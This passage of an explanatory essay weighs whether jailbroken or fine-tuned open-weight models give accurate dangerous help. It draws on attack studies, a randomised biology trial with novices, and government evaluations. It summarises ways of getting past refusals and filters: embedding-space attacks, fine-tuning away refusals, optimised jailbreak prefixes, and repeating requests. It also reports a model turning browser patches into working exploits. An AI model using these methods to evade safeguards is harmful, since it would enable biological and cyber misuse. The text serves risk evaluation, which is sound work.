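Nikolić and colleagues reduce the problem to two questions: whether a jailbreak restores the model's original abilities, and whether those abilities are useful for the intended harm. Their experiments address the first. On the second, they cite Kapoor and colleagues (2024), who argue that it's often unclear whether an attacker could have got the same help elsewhere, such as from an internet search.

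Official evaluations can also leave accuracy unchecked. In *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluated an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. CAISI writes that its biology safeguards test "assesses compliance and detail, not accuracy." Measuring detail was still useful, because public jailbreaks often made GLM-5.2's replies less detailed.

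Computer security is easier to test, because a program can check whether an attack on software works. ExploitBench runs such checks on attacks against known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. GLM-5.2 earned 21.4% of the available credit, compared with 57.2% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. The model also carries out the steps itself in such tests, so much less depends on the user's skill.

### Why poor answers don't make an open-weight model safe

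Even if embedding-space attacks on an open-weight model produced mostly nonsense, that would not show that the model was safe to release. Anyone who can run the attack has the weights, and can also fine-tune the model until it stops refusing.

Schwinn and colleagues compared a universal embedding-space attack with fine-tuning on Llama 2. They fitted the attack to 130 harmful requests, a quarter of their dataset, and fine-tuned a copy of the model on a separate collection of adversarial conversations. They then tested both on the remaining requests. Fine-tuning for 50 iterations gave a success rate of 88.8%. The attack matched that rate after 30 iterations and reached 93.6% after 90, and it used less memory.

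The remaining three quarters of the dataset are about 390 requests, so the difference between 88.8% and 93.6% is about 19 requests. Longer fine-tuning might have closed the gap. Both figures measure only compliance, so the comparison shows that the attack takes little compute to stop a model from refusing, but it doesn't show which method gives better answers.

Other evidence on accuracy favours fine-tuning. It cost little accuracy in the experiments by Nikolić and colleagues, and Che and colleagues recovered far more unlearned knowledge by retraining than by perturbing embeddings. An attacker who gets garbled text from optimised vectors can therefore switch to a method that probably works better. If *a* is the share of questions a model answers correctly under a given method, what the attacker can get is

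$$a_{\text{attainable}} = \max\left(a_{\text{embedding}},\; a_{\text{fine-tuning}},\; a_{\text{prompting}},\; \dots\right)$$

If a model answers 45 of 100 questions correctly under an embedding-space attack and a fine-tuned copy answers 58 correctly, at least 58 correct answers are attainable. The embedding-space result alone is therefore a lower bound.

Government testers take a similar view of refusals in open-weight models. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) writes in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that anyone with the weights can often reverse refusal training easily. CAISI likewise describes its prompt-based tests as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse GLM-5.2.

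For some tasks, models rarely refuse, so an attack has little to overcome. GLM-5.2 refused most requests with an openly malicious purpose, but it refused none of the ten exploit-development tasks that CAISI gave it without one. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, occasionally refused AISI's security tasks, and the testers got past this by repeating the request a few times. An attack success rate measured on openly harmful requests gives no information about tasks like these.

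Poor answers are more reassuring if the fine-tuned copy gives them too. The models that O'Brien and colleagues trained without documents on dangerous biology came closest to still giving poor answers after fine-tuning. However, this protection fails against someone who can put the right documents into the prompt.

### A trial with 153 novices

Testing the last two conditions, that the answer adds something and that the person can use it, requires evidence about people. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that is the largest public experiment of this kind in a biology laboratory.

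The researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet and 76 to use the internet only. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together model how to make a virus from a known genetic sequence. They received objectives and a stocked laboratory but no protocols. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

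Four people in the language-model group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) succeeded at all three tasks in the core sequence: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. The difference could easily have arisen by chance (*P* = 0.759).

Such low rates make the trial a weak test. The researchers had planned for success rates of 40.4% and 18.8%. Given the rate they saw in the internet group, they estimate that the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They therefore afterwards added an analysis that pooled all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimate from this model that access to language models multiplies the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes a reduction of about a quarter and an increase to more than two and a half times the original rate.

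Other results point to a modest benefit. In the language-model group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3% in the internet group, and they did so about six days sooner. More of them also reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. So a measure that counts only finished work may miss some of the benefit.

The DNA task shows how errors can cancel the benefit of a quick answer. Participants needed the models to analyse sequences and recommend fragments and reagents, but the models often did this incorrectly. The language-model group first requested materials sooner than the internet group, but requested the correct materials at about the same rate. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not know enough to recognise a bad answer or ask the right follow-up question. An expert could correct some of the errors, but would also need the model less.

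Correct text may not be enough either if the task depends on handling equipment or judging by eye whether cells are healthy. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, by contrast, describes models that outperform PhD-level experts at writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting experiments. The two findings are compatible because AISI's is about the quality of the text, while the other is about what beginners did with it.

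Participants in the trial used leading closed models with the safety classifiers switched off, so they didn't need optimised vectors to get answers, and the answers didn't suffer from whatever damage an attack causes. An attacked model of the same ability would probably have helped similar novices no more, and perhaps less.

The result does not carry over to later models. The participants used systems such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, with GPT-5 available only for the last two weeks. Newer models make fewer mistakes, and some come with tools for biology. Users may also have become better at getting help from them, since these participants received only four hours of training. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their results as a worst-case estimate. The trial also did not cover everything a real project would require, because the researchers supplied the laboratory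 and materials and split the work into separate tasks.

### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

An embedding-space attack can't extract knowledge that a model doesn't have, so the ability of the best open-weight models limits what such attacks can expose. Several groups have estimated how many months these models trail the best closed ones. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a general index and keeps a separate index for computer security, which appears in its *Open-weight models*. The lags for CAISI in the table are calculated from release dates.

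| Evaluator | What it measured | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | general ability | the leading models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | general ability | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| CAISI | computer security | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI | computer security, short tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI | computer security, long simulated attacks | GLM-5.2 | just under 7 months |
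| Epoch AI | computer security | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

The true gap may be wider. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares public and private benchmarks and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Part of that difference could come from outside companies running the open models badly when they host them for private tests. The gap also looks different in points than in months. Epoch AI puts it at 8 points on its general index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

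The gap between open-weight models and the leading models also closes unevenly. In spring 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in security skills that AISI had seen, and its testers say they can't predict from their results whether open models will make similar jumps. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, Kimi K3, a later open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, did better than GLM-5.2 in a joint British and American test but remained far behind the leading US models.

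A model that is a few months behind the leading ones can still be dangerous, because the danger depends on what it can do. According to Epoch AI, GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases before users had received the updates, for roughly $1,000 each.

Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from April 2026, now appears to be about as capable in general as the models participants used in the trial with novices. It scores 151.6 on Epoch AI's general index, compared with 150.0 for GPT-5 and 147.3 for o3, though the uncertainty ranges overlap and the index doesn't measure help in a laboratory. People can download Kimi K2.6 and alter its refusals as they like. Most experiments on embedding-space attacks used small, older models that are far weaker.

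### What to do with a success rate

The three views of forced answers lead to different advice. If forced answers are taken to reveal what a model knows, evaluators should treat every successful attack as exposure. This suits a developer who has promised to delete someone's personal data, because revealing an address even once does most of the harm, and the reader's skill hardly matters. For dangerous instructions, evaluators would do better to respond to a successful attack by testing whether the answer is correct, since a wrong answer may expose nothing.

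Sceptics would lower the success rate to allow for replies that may be inaccurate. That is reasonable if they base the reduction on a sample of the attack's replies that people have read. It is much less reasonable to use a figure from a different attack, because the loss of accuracy varies so widely. How much a mistake matters also depends on how the developer releases the model. A company that has underestimated the danger of a closed model can add filters or withdraw it, but it can do neither to copies already in circulation if it has published the weights.

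On the third view, evaluators should measure each combination of model, attack and kind of task separately. Zhu and colleagues apply this to safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to deploy. They recommend that a safety case for a frontier model should not rely on the assumption that jailbreaks make the model less capable, and that risk assessments should not discount the help a jailbroken model gives unless evaluators have tested that specific combination.

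Their main reason, besides the small losses they measured in the most capable models, is that an attacker can avoid the trade-off between getting past a filter and getting good answers. They tried each jailbreak on 25 harmful biology requests to three Claude models protected by Anthropic's filters. Some elaborate ciphers got 52% to 92% of requests through but reduced the model's accuracy by about a third. Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated method that optimises prefixes against the filter, got 92% to 100% through and reduced accuracy by less than 5%. For this test, the researchers took 135 prefixes from one run and picked one at random for each question. Prefixes that worked better against the filter did not reduce accuracy any further.

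This is good evidence against relying on degradation, though 25 requests is a small sample. The filter result also counts any exchange the filter didn't block, which could include a refusal or a useless reply. The study's other limits, such as its harmless questions and text-only attacks, apply here too.

For open-weight models, the recommendation doesn't depend on those experiments, because even if a careful study found that embedding-space attacks destroyed most of a model's accuracy, an attacker could fine-tune the model instead. A developer deciding whether to publish weights would learn more by training a copy to stop refusing and testing it on questions with known answers. Nikolić and colleagues ask developers to give outside researchers access to models trained this way, and suggest pairing them with harmful tasks that can be graded reliably, for instance in computer security.

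Known-answer tests can't replace a trial with people, but they can help decide when one is worth running. A trial like the one by Hong and colleagues takes months and a staffed laboratory, and newer models are available by the time it's published. If a model gets the relevant facts wrong under every elicitation method, including fine-tuning, a trial is unlikely to show that it helps people much. If a fine-tuned copy gets them right, a trial is still needed to find out whether beginners can use them.
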